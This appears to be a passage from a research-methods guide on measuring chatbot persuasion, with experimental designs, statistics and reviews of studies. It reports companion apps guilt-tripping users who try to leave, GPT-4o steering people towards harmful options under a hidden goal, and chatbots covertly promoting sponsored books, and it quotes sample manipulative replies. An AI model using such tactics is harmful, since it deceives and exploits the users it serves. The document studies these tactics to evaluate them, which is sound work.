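People may argue less with an AI than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model argued against the participant's view in every conversation, but some participants believed they were talking to another participant and others believed they were talking to a chatbot. Those who believed they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more.

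Tomaino explains this by people's belief that an AI can't be persuaded. In pilot studies, many said that an AI doesn't really hold opinions or that its position is fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind. Deciding not to argue for that reason can be deliberate and sensible. But arguing back can also reveal flaws in a case, so people who don't do it may accept arguments they would otherwise have rejected. A lack of counterarguing therefore shows that people didn't test the reasons very hard, but it doesn't show that they responded automatically.

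An AI label made no difference in a study where almost everyone already knew that they were chatting with an AI, so that finding does not contradict Tomaino's. Tomaino's finding does conflict with a 2025 study by Boissin and colleagues, cited by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, in which conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about the same amount whether people thought their partner was an AI or a person. Arguing back may matter more for questions of taste, where people have only their own reasons to draw on, than for conspiracy theories, where the AI can supply evidence they have never seen. A simple test is to require half the participants to write two objections before they give their final answer. If people argue less with an AI because they see no point in it, this requirement should shrink the AI's advantage.

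### Process dissociation

Automatic and reasoned influences can both affect the same answer, although most of these tests treat a response as one or the other. In 1991, Larry Jacoby introduced process dissociation, a method for estimating how much each contributes. He was studying memory and wanted to separate consciously recollecting a word from merely finding it familiar. Participants read some words and later heard others. In one test, he asked them to accept words from either source, so both recollection and familiarity led them to accept a word they had read. In another, he asked them to accept only words they had heard. They would now reject any word they recollected reading, so they accepted a word they had read only if it was familiar and they did not recollect reading it.

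For persuasion, strong and weak arguments can play the part of Jacoby's two tests. Let *R* be the probability that a person's assessment of the argument decides her answer, so that she accepts a strong argument and rejects a weak one. Let *H* be the probability that she accepts when her assessment does not decide the answer. Then

P(accept strong) = *R* + (1 − *R*)*H*

P(accept weak) = (1 − *R*)*H*

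Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *R*, and the second then gives *H*:

*R* = P(accept strong) − P(accept weak)

*H* = P(accept weak) / (1 − *R*)

Suppose a chatbot recommends several services to tenants, some with a reason that fits their problem and some with a reason that plainly doesn't. It compliments half of the tenants, and half of each group have to remember a number at the same time. The percentages are invented.

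| | Accept with strong reason | Accept with weak reason | *R* | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, no compliment | 67% | 27% | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Full attention, compliment | 79% | 39% | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Distracted, no compliment | 56% | 36% | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Distracted, compliment | 72% | 52% | 0.20 | 0.65 |

In the second row, *R* is 0.79 − 0.39 = 0.40, and *H* is 0.39/0.60 = 0.65. The compliment raises *H* by 0.20 and doesn't affect *R*, while distraction halves *R* and doesn't affect *H*. We would expect this pattern if the compliment works with little attention and reasoning requires more.

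The compliment's effect on acceptance is (1 − *R*) times its effect on *H*. With full attention this is 0.60 × 0.20, or 12 percentage points, and under distraction it is 0.80 × 0.20, or 16 points. So a cue's effect on acceptance can grow under distraction even if its effect on *H* stays the same, because people decide fewer answers by reasoning.

The calculation assumes that *R* and *H* are independent, meaning that the people and occasions on which reasoning decides the answer would have had the same *H* as the rest. This may well be false, because people who examine arguments carefully may also be less easily charmed. Suppose that half of the people who receive a compliment have *R* = 0.7 and *H* = 0.4, and the other half have *R* = 0.1 and *H* = 0.9. The averages are still 0.40 and 0.65. But the group now accepts 46.5% of weak arguments, because

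½(0.3 × 0.4) + ½(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.465

The formula then gives *H* = 0.465/0.60 = 0.775, well above the true average of 0.65. In general, the average acceptance of weak arguments is (1 − *R̄*)*H̄* − Cov(*R*, *H*), where bars mark averages and Cov is the covariance. If *R* and *H* tend to move in opposite directions, the covariance is negative and the estimate of *H* is too high. Calculating *R* and *H* separately for each person helps if everyone judges many arguments, but the two can also vary together from one argument to the next.

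Even an accurate *H* may not measure an automatic response, because it includes every reason for saying yes that doesn't depend on the quality of the argument, such as deliberate politeness and trust in the adviser. Applying the formula to the percentages that Jones and colleagues report, with true answers as strong arguments and false ones as weak, gives an *R* of 0.22 and an *H* of 0.77 for first conversations, and an *R* of 0.03 and an *H* of 0.80 for final ones. The final figures don't show that nearly all acceptance was reflex, since participants knew little about those questions and the AI could make a false answer sound plausible.

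*R* also needs careful interpretation. Suppose a tenant knows that a service is useless to her but can't bring herself to refuse. She has assessed the reason correctly, but the formula counts her answer as one that her assessment did not decide. The evaluator can find such people by asking them, after each decision, whether the reason was a good one.

### Persistence over time

The two-route theories predict that opinions last longer when people have thought about the reasons for them, so researchers can ask for people's opinions again after a month. A delay is most informative when the suspected response should be brief, such as a sense of obligation after a favour, which probably lasts no more than a few hours. If the favour raises sign-ups immediately but has no effect when the chatbot makes the offer the next day, the result is consistent with obligation. If the favour still has its full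 effect a month later, obligation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and people may have concluded from the favour that the chatbot is competent.

A persuasive effect can fade even if people reasoned their way to it, because they forget good evidence and hear arguments for the other side. This may be why most of the AI's effect on political opinions had disappeared five to ten months after conversations full of factual claims. Durability is also hard to compare when so little of the effect remains. If one chatbot's effect falls from 12 points to 1.8 and another's from 10 to 1.5, both have kept 15%, and an experiment would need a very large sample to distinguish 1.8 from 1.5.

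A lasting effect also doesn't show that people reasoned. A tenant may keep a subscription because they forgot to cancel it, and people often find reasons for a choice after making it. Feelings can also persist after people learn that the belief behind them was false, which Sherman and Kim (2002) call affective perseverance. An evaluator could test for this by telling people after the conversation that the chatbot had paid the compliment at random. If they still like the chatbot more than people who received no compliment do, their liking no longer depends on believing that the praise was sincere.

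The first measurement can distort the second. Someone who rated a policy at 70 may remember the number and repeat it a month later, which makes her opinion look more stable than it is. Some participants should therefore skip the rating right after the conversation and wait until the follow-up. Comparisons should also use the share of each effect that remains, because a larger effect has more points to lose. A compliment whose effect falls from 12 points to 6 and an argument whose effect falls from 6 to 3 have both kept half.

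A warning can also weaken over time. In the sleeper effect, people at first discount a message because they distrust its source, but later remember the message and forget why they discounted it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured opinions straight after the conversation, so the people who saw the chatbot's instructions might move towards its position over the following weeks. A follow-up should ask everyone for their opinion before asking what they remember of the disclosure, because the second question could remind them of it.

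## Measuring choices: lessons from research on manipulative design

Most of the experiments so far measured opinions, but a chatbot's manner can also change what people buy, give or keep doing without changing their opinions. The tenant with the deposit dispute might still doubt that she needs a legal-help plan and sign up anyway, because refusing a helpful assistant feels rude. Researchers who only asked her to rate the plan from 0 to 100 would find no effect. Someone else can be convinced that the plan is good and still not want to spend twelve dollars a month on it. Evaluators therefore have to record choices separately from opinions, and researchers who study dark patterns on websites have worked out how to do this.

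### Comparing a steering interface with a neutral one

The basic method in studies of manipulative design is to assign people at random to one of two versions of the same page. Both versions offer the same options and facts, but one makes an option easier to choose or harder to refuse. If more people accept that option on the version that steers them towards it, better reasons can't explain the difference, because both versions give the same information.

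Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, ran two large experiments on manipulative design with representative samples of Americans. In the first, people who had just answered questions about privacy were told they had a data-protection and identity-theft plan, free at first and then billed monthly. In the neutral version, they could simply accept or decline. In the mild version, the buttons were "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options", and anyone who wanted to refuse had to click through more screens. The aggressive version added pages about identity theft that people could not skip for several seconds, and a confusing final question. The plan was invented, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

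Strahilevitz's slides for California's privacy regulator, the CPPA (2022), give these acceptance rates:

| Version | Accepted | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

The two figures for the aggressive version imply that about one person in eight quit. Leaving these people out makes that version look more effective than it was, because they are probably the ones it annoyed most. Chatbot evaluators should likewise count everyone they assigned to a version, including people who close the window.

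We can also estimate how many people the design won over. If *n* is the acceptance rate on the neutral version and *s* the rate on the steering version, then the share of would-be refusers who accepted is at least

(*s* − *n*) / (1 − *n*)

If we count people who quit as refusing, this share is 0.14/0.89, or 16%, for the mild version and 0.26/0.89, or 29%, for the aggressive one. The true shares are higher if steering also put off some people who would otherwise have accepted.

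The mild version is the cleaner test because it gave people no reason to want the plan, except that some may have taken "recommended" as advice. The aggressive version included pages about identity theft, which may have given some people a reason to want the plan.

The aggressive version provoked a strong backlash among participants, but the mild one did not, even though it more than doubled sign-ups. A company that watches only for complaints would therefore notice the aggressive design and miss the mild one. People with less education were significantly more susceptible to the mild version than people with more. An average over all users can hide this difference, so an evaluator should decide in advance which groups to compare and recruit enough people from each.

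Price had little influence on whether people accepted. This matters for the quality criterion because a higher price is a good reason to refuse. An evaluator could offer the legal-help plan at twelve dollars to some tenants and at thirty to others, with and without a compliment. If the compliment shrinks the difference in sign-ups between the two prices, it has made people less responsive to a good reason.

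In their second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested designs separately and found that hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing were especially effective. These designs leave people confused, uninformed or tired. Comparing them with a neutral design therefore rules out better reasons as the cause but doesn't show that people responded to social cues. To study social cues, the evaluator has to make refusing equally clear and easy in every version.

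### Interfaces that behave like bad company

Some interfaces steer people by acting like a person. Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek (2023), in *Computers as Bad Social Actors*, surveyed 80 smartphone users about times when they disliked how a system had addressed them. Eleven of the users then collected irritating notifications for a week, gave interviews and joined workshops. The researchers identified four manipulative tactics: playing on people's emotions, for example by guilt-tripping them or writing "I miss you"; being pushy, which includes nagging; "mothering" people by acting like a worried parent; and being passive-aggressive by hinting at disappointment or judgement.

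Alberts and colleagues distinguish these tactics from social anti-patterns, which bother people because the designers overlooked something. An example is a generic message phrased as personal concern for the user. In an experiment, the message's effect on users matters more than the designer's intention.

The study shows what people dislike, but not whether it changes their behaviour. Someone who resents a guilt trip may ignore it or give in. To find out which happens, an evaluator can build versions of a chatbot that nag or guilt-trip users.

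Nagging needs a careful control group, because repeating an offer gives people more chances to accept it. If 10% of the people who hear an offer accept it each time, whatever the tone, then three offers will win over 27% of them (1 − 0.9³). The chatbot should therefore make up to three offers in every group, and change only what it adds when it repeats them:

| Group | Message after each refusal |
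|---|---|
| Neutral | "The plan is still available. Would you like to add it?" |
| Pushy | "Come on, just say yes. Would you like to add it?" |
| Guilt-tripping | "I worked hard on that table. Would you like to add it?" |

None of these additions gives people a reason to want legal help. A fourth group that hears one neutral offer would show the effect of repetition alone. The evaluator records sign-ups, people who quit, and cancellations before the first payment. The evaluator then asks everyone how useful the plan would be. If guilt-tripping raises sign-ups but not ratings of usefulness, it has changed what people do without making the plan seem more useful.

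### Staying after saying goodbye

Some companion apps already use emotionally manipulative tactics on people who try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user on six apps, chat briefly and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative, and the rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none.

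The researchers then tested the replies on 1,161 people. Each person chatted with a companion called Jessie for fifteen minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you", with a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
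| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A wish to add "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The plea to stay looks designed to make people feel guilty, and it kept them longer than a plain goodbye. However, differences in reported guilt did not explain the effect of any of the replies, and neither did enjoyment. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed for "one more thing". Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer. De Freitas and colleagues did not randomise these feelings, and participants reported them after leaving the chat, so the explanations are less certain than the differences in time.

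The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people answered a manipulative reply. In 75% of these, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. This is some of the best evidence that people keep up social courtesies with chatbots even when doing so delays something they want to do. It doesn't show that they were unable to stop being polite, since a courteous last message takes little effort and can be deliberate.

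The control condition may make the effect look more social than it is. The control message is a plain goodbye, which closes the conversation, so people may reply to a complaint or an unfinished thought simply because it invites an answer. An evaluator could test this by adding a version that ends with an ordinary question, such as "Was there anything else?" Similarly, people may stay after "one more thing" because they want the information it promises. If Jessie gave the information in the same message, any remaining effect could not come from withholding it. The participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they had less reason to leave than someone with something else to do.

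Another 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 74 for the grabbed arm and 70 for the plea to stay, compared with 46 for a neutral reply. "One more thing", the reply that had kept people longest, averaged only 43, so, like the mild dark pattern, it was effective without causing a detectable backlash. However, these ratings only measure what people said they would do with an imaginary app.

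### Adding tactics to a hidden goal

Guilt and curiosity may matter less for purchases and other decisions, where a chatbot can also slant its advice. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people three imaginary decisions each, about either purchases or emotional problems such as a conflict with a close friend. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. The assistant was neutral, had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, or had that goal and a list of established manipulation tactics.

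| Switched to a harmful option | Purchases | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral assistant | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral assistant on purchases, which would still leave a large gap.)

The list of tactics did not increase the number of harmful switches. The assistant without the list was still free to use the tactics, so this result doesn't show that they are useless. That assistant had instructions to consider the user's personality and vulnerabilities and to choose a strategy before each reply. It could also mislead people about the options, which is a matter of argument content. To isolate the effect of the tactics, an evaluator would have to give both assistants the same claims and forbid one from using the tactics.

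The two hidden-goal groups for purchases were also small, with about 38 people each. Even if we treat each person's three decisions as independent, the data are compatible with anything from the list reducing harmful switches by about 15 percentage points to increasing them by about 11. The list may have made the influence easier to notice. In their comments on the purchases, 29% of people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the assistant had the list, compared with 13% when it had only the goal.

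### Sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured choices with small but real consequences. They asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. They made one in five displayed books "sponsored" at random, so the sponsored books were no better than the rest on average. The table shows how many people chose a sponsored book, along with an average detection score. Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were, or zero if they noticed no bias.

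| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference to the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but that share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them.

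Disclosure reduced that share by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The standard errors are consistent with anything from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1, so the labels may have helped somewhat. Salvi and colleagues ran the disclosed version about two weeks after the undisclosed one, with different participants, so chance differences between the samples could have affected the comparison. In the British experiment on policy opinions, by contrast, revealing a chatbot's instructions halved its influence. A "Sponsored" label identifies the promoted book but doesn't disclose that the chatbot is also playing down the others.

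By chance, 20% of choices would have been sponsored books. The subtle chatbot raised that share about half as much as the openly persuasive one did, and its detection score was also about half as high. It still led to more sponsored choices than placing sponsored books first. A test that uses only blatant persuasion could therefore overestimate both how strongly a discreet product steers people and how easily they would notice.

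Much of the persuasion seems to have come from slanted information. The openly persuasive chatbot wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and it added far more warnings and caveats to the unsponsored books. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of these caveats. This link is only a correlation. The findings also concern argument content, so the study provides little evidence about whether praise or friendliness changes what people buy. An evaluator could test that by keeping the book descriptions fixed and changing only the chatbot's manner.

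Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuasion produced genuine conviction, but the measure tests only whether the book was worth more than a dollar to participants. If the chatbot talked someone out of a book she would have loved and into one she will merely like, she would still keep it.

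People could change their minds after learning which books were sponsored. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot and by 1 point in the search group. This is a rough test of the endorsement criterion, and most of those who had kept their book passed it by still keeping the book. An evaluator could make the test stricter by offering to swap the book for one the person had looked at earlier.

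### Effects that build up

People used these chatbots for a single session, but many users return every day. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team, from the University of Oxford and AISI, varied how relationship-seeking the chatbot was: how much it joked, expressed emotion, confided in users and showed an interest in them. They did this with a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait, or subtract to weaken it. Users can't undo this through conversation, as they might with a written instruction. The five versions ranged from very cold to very warm.

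In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Meanwhile, people became sadder about ending their conversations. Their sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the relationship-seeking and cold versions. An evaluator who relied on quality ratings would therefore have missed the attachment.

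Another 1,506 people talked to a chatbot once and answered questions a month later. Relationship-seeking made no detectable difference to people's intention to seek AI companionship in future after one conversation (1.3 points), but it raised that intention by 5.8 points after a month of use. The odds that people chose to say goodbye at the end of the study were also twice as high after a month of use, even though saying goodbye took time. The chatbot version affected that choice only among the daily users. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or many, so differences between the two samples could explain part of these results.

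Attachment was strongest with moderately warm versions of the chatbot. Comparing only the coldest version with the warmest would underestimate the effect, so evaluators should test several levels of a cue.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) also reports an experiment on repeated use. In it, 1,400 American adults used a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in twelve sessions over three weeks. As the title indicates, the harm from flattery can appear in people's dealings with one another rather than in their opinion of the chatbot.

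Neither experiment shows that attached users are easier to sell to. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking raised reliance, which included acting on the chatbot's advice, by only 2.7 points. To test sales directly, an evaluator could give everyone twenty sessions with either a warm or a neutral chatbot. The chatbot would offer the legal-help plan to half of each group in the first session and to the other half in the last. Nobody should get both offers, because refusing the first may affect the response to the second. If *C*₁ and *C*₂₀ are the effects of warmth on sign-ups in the first and last sessions, then *C*₂₀ − *C*₁ is how much that effect grew. People who leave before getting the offer should count as not having signed up.

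### Whether laboratory effects carry into ordinary life

Researchers disagree about how much these experiments reveal about everyday use. In a December 2025 talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen of AISI argued that influence from AI "isn't a future risk". She cited studies with nearly 100,000 participants, along with reported cases of suicide, fraud and belief in conspiracy theories. She also acknowledged that researchers' understanding of cause and effect is immature. Individual cases can't establish whether chatbots caused the harm, since people already in difficulty may use them more.

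Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) studied people making decisions about their own data outside the laboratory. Participants installed a browser extension that randomly changed the design of cookie notices on the websites they visited. Hiding options behind an extra click was the most effective dark pattern, and purely visual changes had smaller effects. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people who had talked to an AI for twenty minutes reported following its advice about health, careers and relationships. This is evidence about actions as well as opinions, but it relies on self-reports. The charity donations that AI persuaded people to make were observed directly, but they came from a one-pound bonus.

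Effects measured in experiments may be smaller in everyday use. Experiments pay people to read and reply, while an ordinary user can skim or leave. If a compliment raises sign-ups by 10 percentage points among people who read the whole conversation, but only one user in five reads that far, the effect across all users may be just 2 points. Experimental choices can also have lower stakes. Sabour and colleagues used imaginary decisions, and Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that people weigh real purchases against their cost. People also have time to reconsider, and most of the effect of AI on political opinions had faded within months.

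Laboratory studies can also underestimate influence. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, some of whom may be the easiest to manipulate. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, whereas a real advertiser would match them to the customer. A study with a single session also can't measure influence that builds up over weeks.

How well the results carry over probably depends on the kind of choice. Clicking "accept" or staying for another minute takes little effort and leaves no time for second thoughts, and the cookie experiment shows that design changes such choices in daily life. Subscribers, however, get a bill every month and a chance to cancel. There is still little evidence that a chatbot's social manner changes decisions like that, so an evaluator testing the legal-help plan should count how many tenants are still paying after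 the second bill as well as how many signed up.

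## A complete evaluation worked through with numbers

Suppose a transcript audit shows that a sleep-advice chatbot tends to praise people just before recommending something. The company that sells it wants to know whether the praise makes people more willing to take the advice, and whether it works even on people who are paying little attention. This example is invented, and its figures are illustrative unless attributed to a named study.

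### The design

Participants keep a sleep diary for a week and then read about two ten-minute bedtime routines, one of stretching and one of breathing exercises. A panel of sleep doctors has judged the routines equally good, each with its own advantages. Participants mark their preference on a scale from 0 (certainly breathing) to 100 (certainly stretching), chat with the assistant and mark the scale again. Akbulut and colleagues used a similar choice between two invented supplements in their health studies. One supplement worked better but carried more risk of side effects, while the other was gentler but less dependable.

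The assistant recommends stretching to a random half of each group and breathing to the other half. The evaluator measures how far each person moves towards the recommended routine. If everybody drifts towards stretching after a few minutes' thought, the drift adds to the shift in one half and subtracts from it in the other, so it cancels out.

The evaluator varies three features of the conversation independently. The arguments are either strong (stretching also eases the back after a day at a desk) or weak (people have stretched for thousands of years). Just before the recommendation, the assistant writes either a compliment, "Your diary gives a wonderfully clear picture of your sleep", or a plain remark of similar length, "Your diary covers the seven nights from Monday to Sunday." During the chat, participants have to remember either an eight-digit number or a single digit, so everyone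 has a memory task but only half find it demanding. The evaluator writes all the assistant's messages in advance.

Crossing these features gives eight groups, an arrangement statisticians call a factorial design. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) recounts their long disagreement about it. Jerzy Neyman concluded that factorial experiments work very well if there are no interactions, while Frank Yates pointed out that only factorial experiments can detect interactions. The company needs a factorial design because it is asking whether the effect of praise depends on attention, which is an interaction.

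### Reading the eight means

| Illustrative mean shift, in points | Full attention | Divided attention |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, praise | 12 | 11 |
| Strong arguments, no praise | 9 | 6 |
| Weak arguments, praise | 4 | 8 |
| Weak arguments, no praise | 1 | 3 |

The cue effect, the number of points that praise adds, is 3 with full attention for both strong arguments (12 − 9) and weak ones (4 − 1). It rises to 5 with divided attention (11 − 6 and 8 − 3). The argument effect, the number of points by which strong arguments beat weak ones, is 8 with full attention, both with praise (12 − 4) and without it (9 − 1). It falls to 3 with divided attention (11 − 8 and 6 − 3).

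The memory task removed more than half of the effect of good arguments and none of the effect of praise. We would expect this if weighing arguments takes a lot of attention and responding to praise takes little. Needing little attention is one of the four features of an automatic response. The experiment provides no evidence about the other three, which concern awareness, intention and control.

Distraction may raise the effect from 3 to 5 by stopping people from discounting the praise, rather than by strengthening their response to it. Praise may push everybody 5 points, and attentive people may then take back 2 because they notice that a compliment about a diary has nothing to do with stretching. Lee's flattery experiment fits this account, since people's suspicion of the flattering computer disappeared when they were busy with another task.

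Distraction narrowed the gap between the shifts produced by strong and weak arguments from 8 points to 3. The gap was the same with and without praise, so praise did not make people worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones. Among distracted people, however, praise increased the shift for both kinds of argument. Those who received it moved 8 points for weak arguments, nearly as far as attentive people without praise moved for strong ones.

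### How many people the evaluation needs

The evaluator assumes that individual shifts vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for first ratings, close to the 19 points in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. She wants an 80% chance of detecting each effect if it is real (80% power), using a two-sided test at the 5% level.

An estimate passes such a test if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of studies to pass, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. If *N* people split evenly between praise and no praise, and σ is the standard deviation, the standard error of the cue effect is

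SE = √(σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*

Setting the effect δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *N* gives

*N* = (5.6σ/δ)²

Establishing a cue effect that averages 3 points across both levels of attention therefore takes (112/3)² people, or about 1,400, with 175 in each of the eight groups. Establishing a 3-point effect under full attention alone would take about 1,400 people in the full-attention groups. The same people can be used to test the effect of argument strength, because each person gets either strong or weak arguments, whether or not they also get praise.

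The rise from 3 to 5 is much harder to detect. It is a difference between two cue effects, each estimated from only half the people, so its standard error is twice as large, at 4σ/√*N*. The required number is then

*N* = (11.2σ/δ)²

Detecting a 2-point rise in the praise effect takes (224/2)², or about 12,500 people in all, which is about 1,570 per group. Detecting the 5-point fall in the argument effect takes only about 2,000 people. A study with 2,000 people could therefore show convincingly that distraction weakens the effect of arguments but leave open how it changes the effect of praise.

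Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) that an interaction half as large as the average effect takes 16 times as many people to detect, because its standard error is also twice as large. The invented results fit this rule. The cue effect averages 4 points over both levels of attention and takes 784 people to detect, while the interaction takes 16 times as many, or 12,544. With only 784 people, the chance of detecting the interaction would be 10%, and estimates that reached significance would average more than three times the true value.

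Some interactions need fewer participants than this. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes 12 types by their shape and the size of the effects involved. An effect that reverses, as the effect of warmth did in the flood-barrier experiment, produces a larger interaction than one that only shrinks or grows.

Researchers sometimes avoid the large sample by testing the cue effect separately at each level of attention. If the effect is significant only when people are distracted, they conclude that distraction made the difference. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this mistake among the reasons why so many small studies seem to find interactions. The evaluator has to test the difference between the two effects directly, because separate tests can give different results by chance. If the cue effect were really 4 points at both levels, about 37% of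 studies with 1,400 people would still find it significant at only one level.

### Cheaper designs

Few companies will recruit 12,500 people to study one compliment. The most obvious saving, dropping the weak arguments, saves nobody, because the formula depends on the total number of people and not on the number of groups. With four groups instead of eight, each would have to be twice as large, and the evaluator would learn nothing about the argument effect. These alternatives do save people:

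| Design | People needed | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention only | 1,400 | Any evidence on whether praise needs attention |
| Divided attention only | 500 | The comparison with attentive people |
| Two chats per person, one with praise and one without | 6,300, or 3,100 if a person's two shifts correlate at 0.5 | A clean comparison, since the first chat may affect the second |
| A harder memory task that doubles the rise to 4 points | 3,100 | Realism, and perhaps people's awareness that they received praise |
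| Testing only whether distraction weakens the cue effect | 4,400 | Evidence that the effect rises |

The last of these is the best choice for most purposes. A response that takes little attention only has to persist when people are distracted, not get stronger. The evaluator can therefore use a one-sided 5% test of whether distraction reduces the cue effect by more than a small margin, such as 1 point. But the reduction in sample size depends on the effect really rising by 2 points under distraction. If the effect were the same at both levels of attention, ruling out a 1-point fall would take nearly 40,000 people. She could accept a wider margin, but she would then have to count the effect as persisting despite a larger loss.

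Asking for a first rating already reduces the number of participants needed. In planning their study, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assumed that first ratings would explain 45% of the variation in final ones. If that holds here, leaving out the first rating would raise the sample from 12,500 to about 22,800. But asking a question can change how people react to what follows, a problem that Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyse formally in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. Someone who has just declared a firm preference for breathing exercises may defend it more stubbornly than if nobody had asked.

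The study would need more participants if it measured only what people choose. If praise raised the share who picked the recommended routine from 50% to 53%, detecting that cue effect alone would take about 8,700 people. The choice is still worth recording, but a company with 1,400 participants shouldn't expect a clear answer from it.

### What percentage was due to praise?

In the full-attention groups, going from weak arguments without praise to strong arguments with praise gained 11 points. Praise accounts for 3 of them, or 27%, whichever ingredient we add first. Now suppose that the group with both ingredients had moved 16 points instead of 12:

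| Illustrative mean shift, in points | No praise | Praise |
|---|---|---|
| Weak arguments | 1 (neither) | 4 (praise only) |
| Strong arguments | 9 (arguments only) | 16 (both) |

The total gain is now 15 points. If we add praise first, it contributes 3 points (4 − 1) and the strong arguments contribute the other 12. If we add the strong arguments first, they contribute 8 points (9 − 1) and praise contributes 7 (16 − 9). Praise therefore accounts for 3 to 7 of the 15 points (20% to 47%), depending on the order. Both figures are arithmetically correct, so a company could quote the lower one to play down the effect of its compliments, and its critics could quote the higher one.

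Splitting the 4-point interaction equally would give praise 5 points, a third of the total. With 1,400 people, the 95% interval for the interaction would run from about −0.2 to 8.2 points, so the evaluator couldn't be confident that the order matters. It would be clearer to omit the percentage and report that praise added 3 points to weak arguments and 7 to strong ones.

### Errors that would spoil the verdict

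#### Adjusting for something that praise changed

Suppose the evaluator lets people chat for as long as they like, and praise makes the conversations longer. A colleague suggests adjusting for length, in case people were persuaded simply by hearing more. Suppose also that half of the participants are curious about sleep, that praise adds 3 points to everybody's shift, and that length has no effect on the shift.

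| | No praise | Praise |
|---|---|---|
| Curious half | Long chat, 6 points | Long chat, 9 points |
| Other half | Short chat, 0 points | Long chat, 3 points |
| Average | 3 points | 6 points |

The averages show that the true effect of praise is 3 points. But in the long chats alone, people with and without praise both moved 6 points on average. Adjusting for chat length hides the effect because it compares curious people who got no praise with a mix of curious and incurious people who did. Adjusting for readability or length in the flood-barrier experiment carries the same risk, because the cues changed both.

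Excluding participants can do similar damage. The evaluator may want to drop those who forgot the eight-digit number, because they may not have been trying. But those who remembered it may have done so by ignoring the assistant, and they are no longer comparable with the one-digit group. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2019), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn that such exclusions can bias a result in either direction and by any amount. They found that 46.7% of experimental articles in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014 had excluded people based on, or adjusted for, variables measured after the treatment.

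Screening people before assigning them to groups is safer, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did with a writing task and two attention checks. A detector still flagged 6.1% of their participants for text that an AI seemed to have written, mostly in the chat itself. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept these people in the main analysis, then showed that removing them hardly changed the results.

#### Treating later ratings as proof of mechanism

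After the chat, the evaluator asks participants how much they trust the assistant. Those who received praise trust it more, and those who trust it more have also changed their views more. This pattern suggests, but does not establish, that praise worked by raising trust. Researchers often test such a claim with mediation analysis, which in this case checks whether the effect of praise shrinks after controlling for trust.

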